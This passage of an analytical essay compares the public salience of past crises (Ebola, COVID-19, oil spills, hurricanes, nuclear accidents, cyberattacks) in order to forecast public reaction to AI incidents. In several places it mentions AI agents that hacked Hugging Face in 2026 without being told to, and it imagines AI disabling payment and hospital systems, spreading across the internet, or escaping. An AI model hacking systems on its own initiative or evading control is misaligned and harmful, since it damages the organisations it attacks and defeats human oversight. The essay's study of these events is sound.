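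Ebola measurably raised public concern in the United States while doing hardly any harm there. Gallup's *Ebola Debuts on Americans' List of Top U.S. Problems* (2014) reported that 5% named Ebola as the country's top problem, as many as named ISIS or education. The poll ran on October 12–15, 2014, while dozens of people were in quarantine after contact with Thomas Eric Duncan, the first person diagnosed with the virus in the United States. Worry was much more common. Pew Research Center's *Ebola Worries Rise, But Most Are ‘Fairly’ Confident in Government, Hospitals* (2014) found that the share of Americans worried about exposure for themselves or their family rose from 32% to 41% that month.

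By November 6–9, mentions of Ebola had fallen to 2%, a half-life of just under three weeks, or two to four weeks allowing for rounding. Riffkin (2014), in *Americans Say Government, Economy Most Important Problems*, noted that mentions of immigration fell from 12% to 7% while Ebola was in the news, then rose to 13% a month later. Riffkin suggests that Ebola overshadowed immigration, but the recovery may also have had a second cause, since President Obama was discussing executive action on immigration by November. Still, an issue that only 5% of people name may be enough to change how often they name other issues for a month.

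The available polls on Zika measure concern rather than salience. In a survey from May and June 2016, Pew Research Center (2016) found that 12% of Americans considered Zika a major threat to themselves and 48% a minor one. That September, the trade publication BenefitsPRO (2016) wrote that Zika was "finally catching up" with swine flu and Ebola in Americans' minds. It compared a poll in which about a third were concerned about the virus with a later one in which 36% wanted Congress to make funding the fight against it a top priority. The two polls used different questions, so they can't show that concern had risen.

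Gallup also asks Americans every year to name the country's most urgent *health* problem, so diseases don't compete with wars and prices for mentions. On this question Ebola reached 18% in 2014, swine flu 16% in 2009 and bird flu 10% in 2005, according to Gallup's *COVID-19 Still Widely Named as Biggest U.S. Health Problem* (2021). COVID-19 reached 69% in November 2020, when 28% named it on the general question about the country's main problem (Gallup, 2020). The health share was therefore about two and a half times the general share for COVID-19, and about nine times for Ebola. If the ratio for swine flu was between those two, roughly 2% to 6% of Americans would have named it on the general question in November 2009, which is in line with the figure for May.

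Gallup has asked about the most urgent U.S. health problem for long enough to compare brief scares with a lasting disease. *"Most Urgent U.S. Health Problem" Still Access to Healthcare* (Gallup, 2009) noted that bird flu and the anthrax letters each appeared prominently one year and had nearly disappeared by the next. In 1987, 62% of respondents named AIDS, and 33% still did in 1999. The share dropped below 10% only in 2001, after treatment had improved. An issue can apparently keep people's attention for a decade or more if the harm continues and nobody can yet stop it.

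### Fatigue and party division

The share of Americans naming COVID-19 as the top problem fell much further than deaths did. The Hill's *Record number of Americans name coronavirus as most urgent health problem* (2020) reported a daily record of 3,157 deaths in early December 2020, above April's 2,603. Two weeks before that record, the share naming the virus was 17 points lower than in April. In March 2022, only 3% named it, although it was still killing at least several hundred Americans a day. Daily deaths were in the same range in July 2020, when 30% named it.

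Part of this decline was a sensible response to a smaller risk. By April 2021 millions were getting vaccinated every day, and Gallup (2021) found Americans less worried about catching the virus than at any time since the pandemic began. People often explain the decline by *pandemic fatigue*, a weariness with the subject and the precautions that closely resembles the boredom in Downs's cycle. But fatigue alone would produce a steady decline, and mentions rose from 8% in June 2021 to 20% the following January, as the Omicron variant spread. Fatigue is more plausible for spring 2020, before there was a vaccine, but George Floyd's murder was then competing for the same survey answers.

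Republicans and Democrats at first gave similar answers when asked to name the top problem. In April 2020, the only notable difference Gallup found among the main demographic groups was that Republicans named economic problems slightly more often than Democrats (17% to 11%). Mentions of the virus rose ten points that July, almost entirely among Democrats, whose share rose 14 points to 38%. By April 2021, 27% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans named the virus.

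Party leaders had been giving their supporters very different messages. The COVID19 Consortium (2020), a research group that surveyed Americans throughout the pandemic, described President Trump as campaigning on law and order and the economy while trying to keep attention off the virus. The virus was still the most common answer in the group's September and October surveys, at 32%. Trump failed to remove it from the national agenda, though he may have lowered its place among Republicans. Gallup suggested that party loyalty also affected answers about the economy. Republicans may have avoided calling the economy a problem because they approved of Trump's handling of it, and Democrats because they put controlling the virus first.

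The gap between the parties narrowed after Joe Biden became president. Between November 2020 and November 2021, the share of Democrats naming viruses as the most urgent health problem fell from 81% to 57%, while the Republican share fell from 56% to 45%. This fits the idea that people are quicker to see a crisis when the other party is in charge. But vaccines arrived in the same year, and Democrats were more concerned to begin with, so the polls can't isolate the effect of the change of president.

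### Concern about the next pandemic

Americans remained concerned about pandemics after COVID-19, but few still named the disease as the country's top problem. The Washington Times (2022) reported that an average of between 4% and 6% did so in Gallup's polls that year, and much of that came from January and February. *How likely is a new pandemic in the future?* (Rascius, 2025) describes a May 2025 YouGov poll in which 69% of Americans thought another widespread outbreak of disease was likely within ten years. If one came, 45% wanted a vaccine to be the government's top priority, with Democrats (68%) about twice as likely to say so as Republicans (32%).

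Two outbreaks in 2026 tested whether this concern would make disease a top problem again. Hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship that spring, and an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo became the third largest on record. NPR's *COVID is shaping Americans' reaction to Ebola and hantavirus* described frightened questions online and a rise in Google searches containing the word "pandemic". In late June, four in ten adults told KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, that the country was less prepared for a pandemic than in 2020. Yet in every Gallup poll from April to September, under 0.5% named diseases as the top problem.

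Many people had not formed a view of the outbreak. SSRS (2026), whose panel supplied most of the respondents, reported that 39% of the 1,321 adults in the same KFF poll weren't sure whether the government was doing enough to keep Ebola out of the United States. So even a million deaths within living memory did not make Americans name a new outbreak on another continent as the top problem. For forecasts several years ahead, the lasting rise in concern after an AI disaster could be practically zero if the danger had receded.

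### An AI event that disrupts daily life

Suppose AI agents kept disabling payment networks and hospital systems for two months, and officials had to shut down other services to contain them. COVID-19 is the best reason to think such an event could take AI past the 22% to 32% it would need for first place. New waves of disruption could also bring AI back up the list long after the first shock, which a forecast based on terrorism's four-week half-life would miss. But COVID-19 is a single, extreme case. A disruption that lasted a week or affected one region would be closer to Ebola or swine flu, which stayed in single digits.

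The public would also have to see AI as the cause. Everyone called the pandemic by the same name, but people might blame failing payment systems on a cyberattack, a bank's incompetence or a foreign government's sabotage. If somebody used AI to design a pathogen, most people would presumably name the disease rather than AI as the top problem. Job losses are harder to compare. In 2020 people named the virus rather than unemployment, possibly because they expected the jobs to return when it was gone. Workers who thought AI had taken their jobs for good would have less reason to name the cause, and might say "jobs" instead.

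COVID-19 also held attention for reasons that probably wouldn't apply to an AI event. It could kill anyone's parents, and officials published new counts of cases and deaths every day, whereas no government publishes a daily count of AI agents at large. A vaccine took most of a year to develop. Engineers can often restore a computer system from backups within days or weeks, and if they did so after an AI event, AI's share might fade about as fast as Ebola's did.

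## Climate disasters, industrial accidents and cyberattacks

Hurricane Katrina flooded most of New Orleans in August 2005 and killed more than a thousand people. In 2010 an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico leaked for almost three months. Neither disaster became the top concern in Gallup's polls, and most other storms, fires, accidents and hacks hardly showed up in them. A serious AI incident would probably resemble these events more than September 11 or COVID-19, because most of them harmed one region or industry and ended within weeks.

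### Katrina and the Gulf oil spill

Gallup counted answers about both disasters in its category for natural disasters, although the spill was an industrial accident.

| Disaster | Before | Highest | A month later | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katrina, August 2005 | 0% | 13% | 6% | – |
| Gulf oil spill, April to July 2010 | 1% | 18% | 7% | 3% |

According to Gallup's *In U.S., Economy, Oil Spill Rank as Most Important Problems* (2010), mentions of the oil spill rose more in a single month than those of any other problem since the monthly series began, except terrorism after September 11. The drilling rig exploded on April 20, killing eleven workers, but two weeks later just 1% of Americans named the spill as the country's most important problem. The share reached 18% in mid-June, after BP, the company that leased the rig, had tried and failed for weeks to stop the leak.

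Mentions then fell to 7% by July 8–11, though engineers did not stop the leak until July 15. Gallup's *Economy Dominates as Nation's Most Important Problem* (2010) suggests that either the spill was no longer new or people were becoming more confident that somebody would fix it. The timing favours the first explanation, though BP was already fitting a better cap that weekend. Gallup's *Economy Remains Top Concern as Nov. Elections Draw Nearer* (2010) found 3% in August. Assuming a baseline of 1% and no lasting rise, the half-life was about two and a half weeks in both intervals, so a constant half-life fits the spill better than it fits terrorism or COVID-19.

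Katrina faded more slowly, with a half-life of about four weeks. It also came closer to first place than the spill did, despite its lower share. The leading problem in September 2005 was the Iraq war, with only 16% (Jones, 2005, *Public's Economic Outlook Remains Pessimistic*). The spill came third, behind the economy and unemployment. By 2007, mentions of disaster relief in Gallup's polling were below 0.5%, so Katrina left no lasting rise in its own category.

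Katrina seemed much more important to the public in a poll that listed priorities than in one that asked an open question. HeraldNet's *Poll charts Katrina’s impact* describes an AP-Ipsos poll, taken as another big storm approached the Gulf Coast, that asked people to rank priorities for the president and Congress. Recovery from Katrina came far ahead of the economy, petrol prices and Iraq. In the same month, only about one in eight Americans named the disaster when Gallup asked its open question.

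Of the two, the oil spill is the more useful comparison for AI. It killed few people and directly affected only one region, yet it reached a higher share than terrorism did after the Paris and San Bernardino attacks. A similar share would be plausible if an AI system spread across the internet and its developers spent weeks publicly trying to stop it. If a company instead disclosed an escape only after dealing with it, the public would have no ongoing effort to follow.

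Gallup could count an answer that blamed BP or offshore drilling under natural disasters. After an AI-caused power failure, a forecaster should likewise check for categories that are new or have grown, such as "Infrastructure", as well as the technology category.

### Storms, fires and climate change

As with AI, far more people worry about climate change than name it as their country's main problem. Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026) reports that 44% of Americans told Gallup in March 2026 that they worried "a great deal" about it, the third-highest share since 1989. That month, under 0.5% named the environment, pollution or climate change as the country's main problem. The figure was 1% in every poll from April to September.

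Big storms and fires have not changed this much.

| Disaster | Naming the environment before | Naming it after |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Sandy, October 2012 | under 0.5% (October) | 1% (November and December) |
| Hurricanes Helene and Milton, September and October 2024 | under 0.5% (September) | 2% (October) |
| Los Angeles fires, January 2025 | 2% (December) | 1% (February) |

Each of these changes could be sampling error. Jones and Saad (2012), in *USA Today/Gallup Poll*, report 2% for the environment in September 2012, so the share was lower after Sandy than two months earlier. Their table has no category for natural disasters. In Gallup's polls, disaster response reached 1% after Helene and Milton in 2024 and was under 0.5% in January 2025, when the Los Angeles fires began a few days into the interviews.

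Pew Research Center's *Most Hearing Mixed Economic News on Eve of Election* (2012) found that 53% of Americans had followed Sandy very closely, more than had followed the presidential election that closely. Gallup found that 47% had followed the oil spill very closely, which put it among the ten most closely followed stories since 1991. Yet 18% named the spill as the main problem, while practically nobody named Sandy. Competition from the economy can't explain the difference, because similar shares named economic problems in the two polls (57% in June 2010 and 64% in November 2012).

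A better explanation is that Sandy was over. By mid-November people could see it as a tragedy that the authorities were dealing with, whereas BP was visibly failing to plug its well, and many Americans were furious about the government's slow response to Katrina. People may name an event as a problem mainly when somebody is failing to solve it. This fits Wlezien's point that Gallup's question measures whether something seems to be wrong, but three disasters are too few to test the idea.

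Sandy may have had some effect on concern about climate change. GlobeScan's *Weather Drives American Public's Climate Concern* (2013) concludes that the storm made climate change seem more serious to Americans, though less so than Katrina had. The share calling it "very serious" rose from 39% in 2011 to 44% in March 2013, five months after the storm. If both surveys had 1,000 respondents, as the 2013 one did, the increase is statistically significant without weighting, but not with a design effect of 2. Other events between 2011 and 2013 could also have contributed to the increase.

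GlobeScan's chairman thought violent weather might be affecting Americans "in a diminishing way". Mass shootings show a diminishing effect more clearly. After two students killed 13 people at Columbine High School in April 1999, mentions of guns rose from nothing to 10%, and mentions of crime from 13% to 24%, according to Gallup's *Economy Still Top Problem in U.S. but Less So Than in Past* (2012). After a gunman killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, 1% mentioned guns and 3% mentioned crime in the next poll. The Iraq war was drawing answers away from other problems in 2007, so familiarity is only part of the explanation. Gallup adds that Americans may see shootings as a series of local problems. They could see hacked companies the same way.

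Disasters also prompt people to think about climate change only if they connect the two, and whether they do often depends on their party. During the severe fire season of 2020, YouGov found that two-thirds of Democrats attributed the severity of the fires to climate change and two-thirds of Republicans did not. Beliefs about whether the climate was changing, and why, had hardly moved. Scientists often can't settle the argument before public interest fades. Climate Central notes that a major study of Hurricane Sandy's causes came out almost ten months after the storm, when national interest had gone. Investigators of an AI-run attack might also need months to establish what the AI had done by itself, and by then mentions that halve every four weeks would have nearly vanished.

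### Does living through extreme weather raise concern?

Researchers have studied how climate disasters affect public opinion far more thoroughly than the effect of any AI event. In *A meta-analysis of the relationship between climate change experience and climate change perception*, Xia, Ye and colleagues (2022) combined 302 results from 70 articles, covering about 351,000 people in 12 countries. The articles compared people's experience of floods, heat, storms and other events with their beliefs, worries and policy views about climate change.

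The average correlation was 0.098, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Exposure could therefore account for about 1% of the differences between people (the square of the correlation). Simpler statistical models gave lower correlations, between 0.05 and 0.06. There were also signs of publication bias, meaning that journals may have been more likely to publish studies that found clear effects.

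The type of event made some difference. Floods, droughts and unusual temperatures had weak but statistically significant correlations with climate views. For cyclones, the correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.15, and their average was not statistically distinguishable from zero. There were only two results for wildfires, both close to zero, which are too few to support a conclusion.

Studies that asked people whether they had experienced extreme weather found higher correlations with climate concern than studies that used records of who was exposed. Some of the apparent effect may run the other way, because people who already worry about the climate are more likely to remember a hot July as extreme. Surveys about AI will probably have the same problem. People who say that AI has harmed them will probably be more worried about it, but that wouldn't prove that the harm caused the worry.

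In Norway, people whose own homes had flooded were more concerned about the climate, but living near a flood made no difference. Longer warm spells affect beliefs more than short ones, though each extra degree Celsius raises worry by only about 1.2%. Most of these studies measure each person only once, so they can't show how long it takes for half of the effect to fade.

Two worldwide studies seem to disagree about whether disasters change people's views on climate change. One, described in the blog Informed Comment (2025), compared countries and found that support for climate policy was not generally stronger where disasters hit more people. Support was slightly stronger where wildfires did, but that link disappeared once the analysis accounted for the size of the country and people's overall belief in climate change. The other study compared individuals, and AlphaGalileo's *Extreme weather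 shapes climate change perceptions worldwide* presents personal experience as something that can help people see the threat.

Both studies can be right, because one measured support for policies and the other a sense of threat, and because a disaster in one province may mean little to people in another. The second study also found large regional differences that exposure doesn't explain. More than four in ten people in Oceania had lived through an extreme event in the past five years, the highest share of any region, but South Americans were the most likely to call climate change a very serious threat. According to AlphaGalileo, news coverage, political leaders and culture may influence how people interpret their experience.

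Surveys that find small effects might miss larger effects on people's instincts. The Association for Psychological Science's *After the Storms, A Different Opinion on Climate Change* describes an experiment by the psychologist Laurie Rudman on New Jersey students' attitudes to politicians with green policies. After Hurricanes Irene and Sandy, students were more favourable to such politicians on a measure of automatic reactions, and relied more on their gut feelings when choosing. But the experiment tested different students before and after the storms, so Rudman's team could not tell whether any individual had changed. The sample was also limited to students in one of the states that Sandy hit hardest.

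### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Nuclear accidents have changed what Americans think of a technology much more clearly than storms have changed what they think about the climate. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, and little radiation escaped. CBS News asked Americans over several decades whether they approved of building more nuclear plants:

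| CBS News poll | Approved of new plants |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 69% |
| April 1979, after Three Mile Island | 46% |
| 1986, after Chernobyl | 34% |
| 2008 | 57% |
| March 2011, after Fukushima | 43% |

Polls found low approval of nuclear power around the time of each accident, but the long gaps between polls make it hard to tell how much each accident lowered it. Some of the 23-point fall between 1977 and 1979 may have happened before Three Mile Island, since the campaign against nuclear power was already growing. Chernobyl, a far deadlier accident in Soviet Ukraine, then lowered approval further or kept it from recovering.

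The effect of Fukushima on American opinion seems to have been brief. Gallup, which asks a different question, found that 57% of Americans favoured using nuclear energy as a source of electricity just before the tsunami wrecked the plant in March 2011, and 57% still did a year later. Support then fell to 44% by 2016 without any new accident, at a time when fuel was cheap and Americans had less reason to want other sources of energy. By 2023 it had recovered to 55%, the highest since 2012. Over those years, ordinary changes in the energy market apparently influenced opinion more than the meltdowns did.

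There is little evidence on salience. Gallup did not ask its question about the country's main problem every month in 1979 or 1986, so it could have missed a short burst of mentions. The polls were better timed for Fukushima, with one starting eight days before the tsunami and the next four weeks after it. The share of Americans naming any economic problem fell from 72% to 66% between those polls and was back up to 74% a month later (Gallup lists the full series). Even if the accident caused that whole dip, which is unlikely, it drew very little attention away from the economy. Many Americans had turned against new reactors that March, but there is no sign that many of them thought reactors were the country's main problem.

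Germany reacted much more strongly, although the accident did no harm there. Angela Merkel's government had extended the working lives of German reactors only months before, but within three months of Fukushima it had decided to close all of them by 2022. Voters were paying attention to nuclear power, which was a leading issue in a state election that brought the Greens to power two weeks after the tsunami. The distant accident revived an argument that a large anti-nuclear movement had been having with German governments since the 1970s.

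### Organised groups and existing arguments

Birkland compared disasters partly to find out why similar amounts of damage lead to such different amounts of political attention. His lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare list five things that could explain it:

- news coverage;
- damage and deaths;
- how large an area the disaster affected;
- how many groups mobilised to discuss it;
- what those groups thought of existing policy.

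These explained attention to earthquakes better than attention to hurricanes, which Birkland says is because there was more politics around earthquakes. Scientists, engineers and officials had formed a group that wanted safer buildings, and they had a federal programme to argue about, the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program. When Congress held hearings on earthquakes without a particular disaster in mind, witnesses mostly talked about that programme. Witnesses at hurricane hearings mostly talked about relief money, whether or not a storm had just struck. According to Mowl, who summarised the book for an MIT course, Birkland attributes this difference to the earthquake experts' broad and united coalition.

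Oil spills and nuclear accidents differ from earthquakes and storms because there is someone to blame. After the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill of 1989, Congress ended more than ten years of inaction by passing a law that made oil companies file spill-response plans and train their workers to respond. *US environmental policy and politics from the 1960s to the 1990s* describes this law and stresses that policy entrepreneurs, people who promote a particular reform for years, are often ready to exploit the opening such an event creates. Matejova's *Silver Linings* argues that the *Torrey Canyon* (1967), Santa Barbara (1969) and *Exxon Valdez* spills exposed failing institutions and forced governments to change course. Since Matejova chose some of the most influential spills in history, the cases don't show how often a spill has this effect.

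Three Mile Island led to less legislation, even though it was at least as frightening. An existing anti-nuclear movement gave the accident much of its impact by explaining what it meant, but the industry and its supporters were also organised and could point out that the reactor's containment had held. In a field this divided, an accident gives both sides more to argue about but does not necessarily lead to new laws.

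Extreme weather seems to produce even less reform. In a Niskanen Center podcast, the political scientist Sam Rowan reports that temperature shocks and natural disasters don't appear to lead to climate policy reforms at any level of government anywhere in the world. The other guest, Peter Howe, says their effects on opinion are limited and inconsistent, but he co-wrote the meta-analysis by Xia and colleagues, so his view doesn't independently confirm its findings.

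Salience is therefore a poor guide to how a disaster will change policy. As many as 18% of Gallup's respondents named the Gulf spill as the country's most important problem, but Congress passed no safety law comparable to the one that followed the *Exxon Valdez*. The Obama administration did suspend deep-water drilling for several months and break up the agency that regulated it. In 2022, Congress passed the largest climate law in American history even though the environment was far from the top of Gallup's list. That law had organised supporters and a party that wanted it. Three years later another Congress repealed much of it, and low salience may have made that easier, because few voters were likely to name climate as the reason for their vote.

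AI already had some of the conditions Birkland considers important before the summer of 2026. Several states had passed laws on advanced AI, and the sponsors of those laws quickly cited the companies' disclosures as proof that such laws were needed. The industry is also well organised and well funded, so a larger incident could lead either to a quick law, as the *Exxon Valdez* did, or to a stalemate like the one after Three Mile Island, and Gallup's figure of 1% is consistent with either outcome.

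### Cyberattacks and computer failures

Earlier cyberattacks should be the best comparison for AI systems that hack companies or disrupt services, but no poll seems to have measured the salience of any of the four best-known cases. Gallup has no category for cyberattacks, so it may have counted some people who were worried about them under "National security", "Situation with Russia" or "Fuel/Oil prices".

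1. **WannaCry, May 2017.** Malicious software locked computers in some 150 countries and demanded payment, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments.
2. **SolarWinds, discovered in December 2020.** Russian spies got into US government agencies and companies through updates to widely used software. Few people outside those organisations could have noticed.
3. **Colonial Pipeline, May 2021.** Criminals attacked the company that runs the largest fuel pipeline on the East Coast, which shut it down for almost a week. Drivers queued for petrol, and many stations ran out.
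4. **CrowdStrike, July 2024.** A faulty update from a security company crashed about 8.5 million computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals and banks. It was an accident, but for most people it looked much like an attack.

Gallup's figures allow rough checks on the last two. The pipeline closed on May 7, 2021, four days into Gallup's interviews. The share naming any economic problem, which includes fuel prices, rose from 14% in April to 21% in May. It was 23% in June and 20% in July, even though the petrol queues were gone by June. Prices in general were rising quickly that spring, and this is a more likely reason than the attack for most of the increase.

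The Gallup category nearest to the CrowdStrike failure was again "Advancement of computers/technology". Nobody named it in the September 2024 poll, whose midpoint was a little over seven weeks after the failure. If a temporary rise had faded as quickly as concern about the oil spill, with a half-life of two and a half weeks, about an eighth of it would have been left by then. After a rise to 10%, more than 1% of people should still have named technology, and Gallup would probably have found at least a few of them. After a rise to 3% or 4%, the poll could have missed the few who remained. We can therefore rule out a large and moderately lasting effect, but not a small one.

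Although cyberattacks had low salience, the public was concerned about them and the US government introduced new rules. In an AP-NORC poll in the autumn after the Colonial Pipeline attack, about nine in ten Americans were at least somewhat concerned about hacking of things like their personal information, banks, government agencies or utilities. Within weeks of the attack, the government issued its first compulsory cybersecurity requirements for pipelines, and in 2022 Congress passed a law to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious attacks. Officials and security experts had wanted rules of this kind for years, so the attack gave them a chance to act, much as the *Exxon Valdez* spill did for supporters of oil-spill legislation.

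These cases suggest that a brief disruption carried out by AI is unlikely to raise mentions of technology to even 10% in Gallup's polling. The CrowdStrike failure stranded travellers around the world, but engineers fixed most of the damage within days. An AI attack could differ because it might keep adapting to the repairs, and because people would find it more interesting than a bad update. But AI also carried out the Hugging Face break-in in 2026, and mentions of technology stayed at about 1%.

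### Problems that accumulate slowly

The largest and longest rise in Gallup's monthly series built up over sixteen months, so a single event may not be what puts AI at the top of public concerns.

| Gallup poll | Named any economic problem |
|---|---|
| October 2007 | 22% |
| February 2008 | 49% |
| June 2008 | 65% |
| September 8–11, 2008 | 60% |
| October 2008 | 69% |
| February 2009 | 86% |
| September 2013 | 48% |

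When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on September 15, 2008, the event people remember from the financial crisis, the share of people naming economic problems had already risen 38 of the 64 points it would gain in total. It had climbed as house prices fell, fuel became more expensive and employers cut jobs, and it did not drop below 50% until September 2013. The share also rose gradually during the inflation of 2021 and 2022, from 9% in January 2021 to 46% in October 2022, with no clear starting date. These combined figures aren't comparable with terrorism's 46%, but they stayed high for far longer.

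Problems that build slowly don't always become top public concerns, as climate change shows. Scientists have documented it for decades, and Americans worry about it more than they did in the early 2010s, but the share naming the environment as the most important problem is still 1%. This is probably because climate change disrupts people's lives less often than economic problems do. Households notice inflation every week, and a shrinking job market frightens people who still have jobs. People mostly notice climate change through separate disasters in different places, and they can blame each one on something else.

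Repeated AI events could make concern grow or have less effect each time. If employers kept cutting jobs because of AI, worry could grow for years, as it did after 2007, although Gallup's table might count much of it as concern about unemployment. If models kept breaking into companies that most people had never heard of, each case might matter less than the one before, as happened with mass shootings. Concern could then rise steadily in polls that ask about AI by name, while almost nobody mentioned AI unprompted.

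## Judging which features of an AI event would move the public

Far more Americans named the 2010 Gulf oil spill as the country's main problem than named Hurricane Sandy, although the storm killed many more people. Forecasters therefore can't predict the public's response to an alarming AI event from the damage alone. Psychologists who study how people judge risks have suggested other features to look for, although most of their research measures concern rather than salience.

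### Why some risks frighten people more than others

In the 1970s and 1980s, psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how new or how controllable each one seemed. Two groups of qualities accounted for most of the differences in their ratings. One was *dread*, which was high for hazards seen as uncontrollable, unfair and able to kill many people at once. The other was *unfamiliarity*, which was high for hazards seen as new, hard to observe and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored high on both. People wanted strict regulation mainly for the hazards they dreaded. As *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* explains, this approach assumes that risk is subjective. The expected number of deaths is therefore only one of the things people consider.

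Slovic also thought that public alarm depends partly on what an accident signals about future risk. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm elsewhere, because people know roughly how trains work and why they crash. But a small accident in an unfamiliar system can alarm a whole country if it suggests that worse is coming, as the accident at Three Mile Island did, though it killed no one.

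By these standards, the AI break-ins of July 2026 were very unfamiliar but not very dreadful. It was new for AI agents to hack a company nobody had told them to attack, and experts disagreed about what the attack meant. But nobody died, and most people had nothing at stake at Hugging Face, the company that was hacked. A forecaster using Slovic's theory would expect people to worry about what AI might do next, and polls did find a lot of that worry. The theory doesn't predict whether people would name AI as a bigger problem than the cost of living.

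In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the *availability heuristic*, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the case of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. The paper reports that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the famous warnings of 2023 and rose only when such deaths were in the news in late August 2025. But when Gallup asked about the country's main problem that November, under 0.5% named technology. A vivid case can apparently increase searches without changing poll answers ten weeks later.

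The theory of *social amplification of risk*, which Roger Kasperson, Slovic and others proposed in 1988, describes what happens between an event and the public's reaction. Journalists, scientists, officials, campaigners and friends pass on information about the event, and each can make it seem bigger or smaller. The reaction then has further effects, such as lawsuits, lost sales and new laws, which make more news. The theory is useful for identifying whose behaviour to watch, but it can explain almost any outcome afterwards, because a strong response counts as amplification and a weak one as *attenuation*. Forecasters therefore have to decide beforehand which features of an event should amplify concern and which should attenuate it.

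### A checklist of eight features

The questions below are ones that a forecaster could try to answer within a few days of an event.

| Feature | Question to ask | July 2026 break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Did anyone die, or come close to it? | Nobody |
| Personal exposure | Can ordinary people imagine it happening to them? | Hardly, since the victims were technology companies |
| Duration | Is the danger continuing while people read about it? | The attack was over, though more disclosures followed |
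| Images and identifiable victims | Is there something to film, or a person to feel sorry for? | Neither |
| Clear responsibility | Will people blame AI, or something else? | Disputed between the models and OpenAI |
| Agreement among leaders | Do both parties and most experts describe the same danger? | No |
| Repetition | Are similar events following, and are they worse? | Yes, but some were less serious |
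| Competing news | What else would people name as the main problem? | The government, prices and the Iran war |

Deaths, personal exposure and images probably affect mainly how many people respond, while duration and repetition affect how long they keep responding. Responsibility for the event determines whether people respond by mentioning AI or something else. Nobody can calculate reliable weights for these features from past disasters, because there are too few cases and the features tend to occur together, as almost all of them did on September 11.

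*Deaths.* An event with many deaths is almost certain to lead the news, which is the best reason to put deaths on the list. Otherwise, the number of deaths is a poor guide to how much an event would move the public, as the smaller terrorist attacks and plots showed.

*Personal exposure.* *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance* describes three parallel survey experiments with Chinese internet users, each about a different risk of generative AI. Acceptance of the technology fell most in the scenario about losing personal property, less in the one about harm to social welfare, and least in the one about conflicts between technology and ethics. This supports the idea that people react most to risks to their own possessions, but being less willing to accept a product is not the same as naming it as a national problem. The Norwegian research on floods also suggests that exposure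 has to be very close to matter.

The Gulf oil spill is the best evidence that an event's duration affects public concern, because for weeks people could watch BP fail to stop the leak. No experiment seems to have tested this effect, and other features of the spill could explain part of the public's response.

*Images and identifiable victims.* In charity experiments, people gave roughly twice as much to help one named child as to help large numbers of children described in statistics. Those experiments measured sympathy, so they are only indirect evidence that this feature would move the public. The July break-ins gave journalists very little to show. One outlet illustrated its column with Hugging Face's logo, and another used a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive sitting next to President Trump.

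*Clear responsibility.* *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) reviews conflicting findings from earlier research about whom people blame for harm by AI. One group of researchers found that people overwhelmingly blamed the developers or users of a harmful algorithm. Another found that American adults gave governments and individuals more responsibility for governing AI than they gave corporations. Neither result suggests that people would blame "AI" itself, as they would have to for Gallup's technology category to rise.

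COVID-19 is evidence that agreement among leaders matters, since Republicans and Democrats moved apart as their leaders did. It is less clear whether agreement would raise overall concern or only make it more even between the parties. The heads of the four biggest AI companies agreed on a slower pace in September 2026 without any visible effect on Gallup's figures.

In theory, repeated incidents could either raise or lower public concern. Each new incident adds an example that people can recall, which should increase concern, but it also makes AI incidents more familiar, which could reduce it. *AGI imagined* predicts that people will perceive less risk from AI as they get used to it, have good experiences with it and see governments regulate it. That prediction assumes that the dangers don't materialise in the meantime, so it would apply better to a long quiet period than to a run of worsening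 attacks.

*Competing news* is the easiest feature to check, because Gallup's most recent table lists the problems people already name. A forecaster can check it before an AI event happens, and should check again after each monthly poll.

### What survey experiments have measured

Experiments can isolate the effect of one feature or message, whereas polls taken before and after a real event also pick up the effects of everything else in the news. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI risk, three conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited online. Two were in the United States and one was split evenly between the United States and Britain. Each treatment group saw five news headlines with their opening lines, about AI's existential dangers, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a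 control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in content but not tone.

The headlines about existential danger made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 10, it rose by 0.31 points, about 3% of the range, and this was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple hypothesis tests. All groups thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from those immediate harms and found no consistent evidence that it does.

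These experiments measured something close to concern, not salience, and the headlines described general risks rather than a specific incident. Participants answered immediately, so we don't know how long the effect lasted.

Li and colleagues came closer to showing people an incident by randomly assigning 960 Americans to scenarios based on publicly reported AI failures. In one scenario, participants imagined asking a fictional chatbot for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy. Most participants recognised failures visible in a chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts, but they often missed failures that began with the developers, such as problems in data collection. Li and colleagues measured awareness and perceived risk, again not salience, and did not set out to estimate how much an incident raises concern. Their result suggests that after an AI-run attack, people might notice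 what the system did more readily than the company's decision to test it without safeguards.

The weakest study found the largest change in opinion. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard about the book Soares co-wrote. Their median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who thought reducing this risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. These people had chosen to attend, were already very worried and gave their second answers right after hearing the case for worry, so the result can't be generalized to the public. It is some evidence that an hour or two of explanation can change opinions more than a few headlines can, particularly among newcomers to the subject. Most people would learn about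 an AI incident from headlines.

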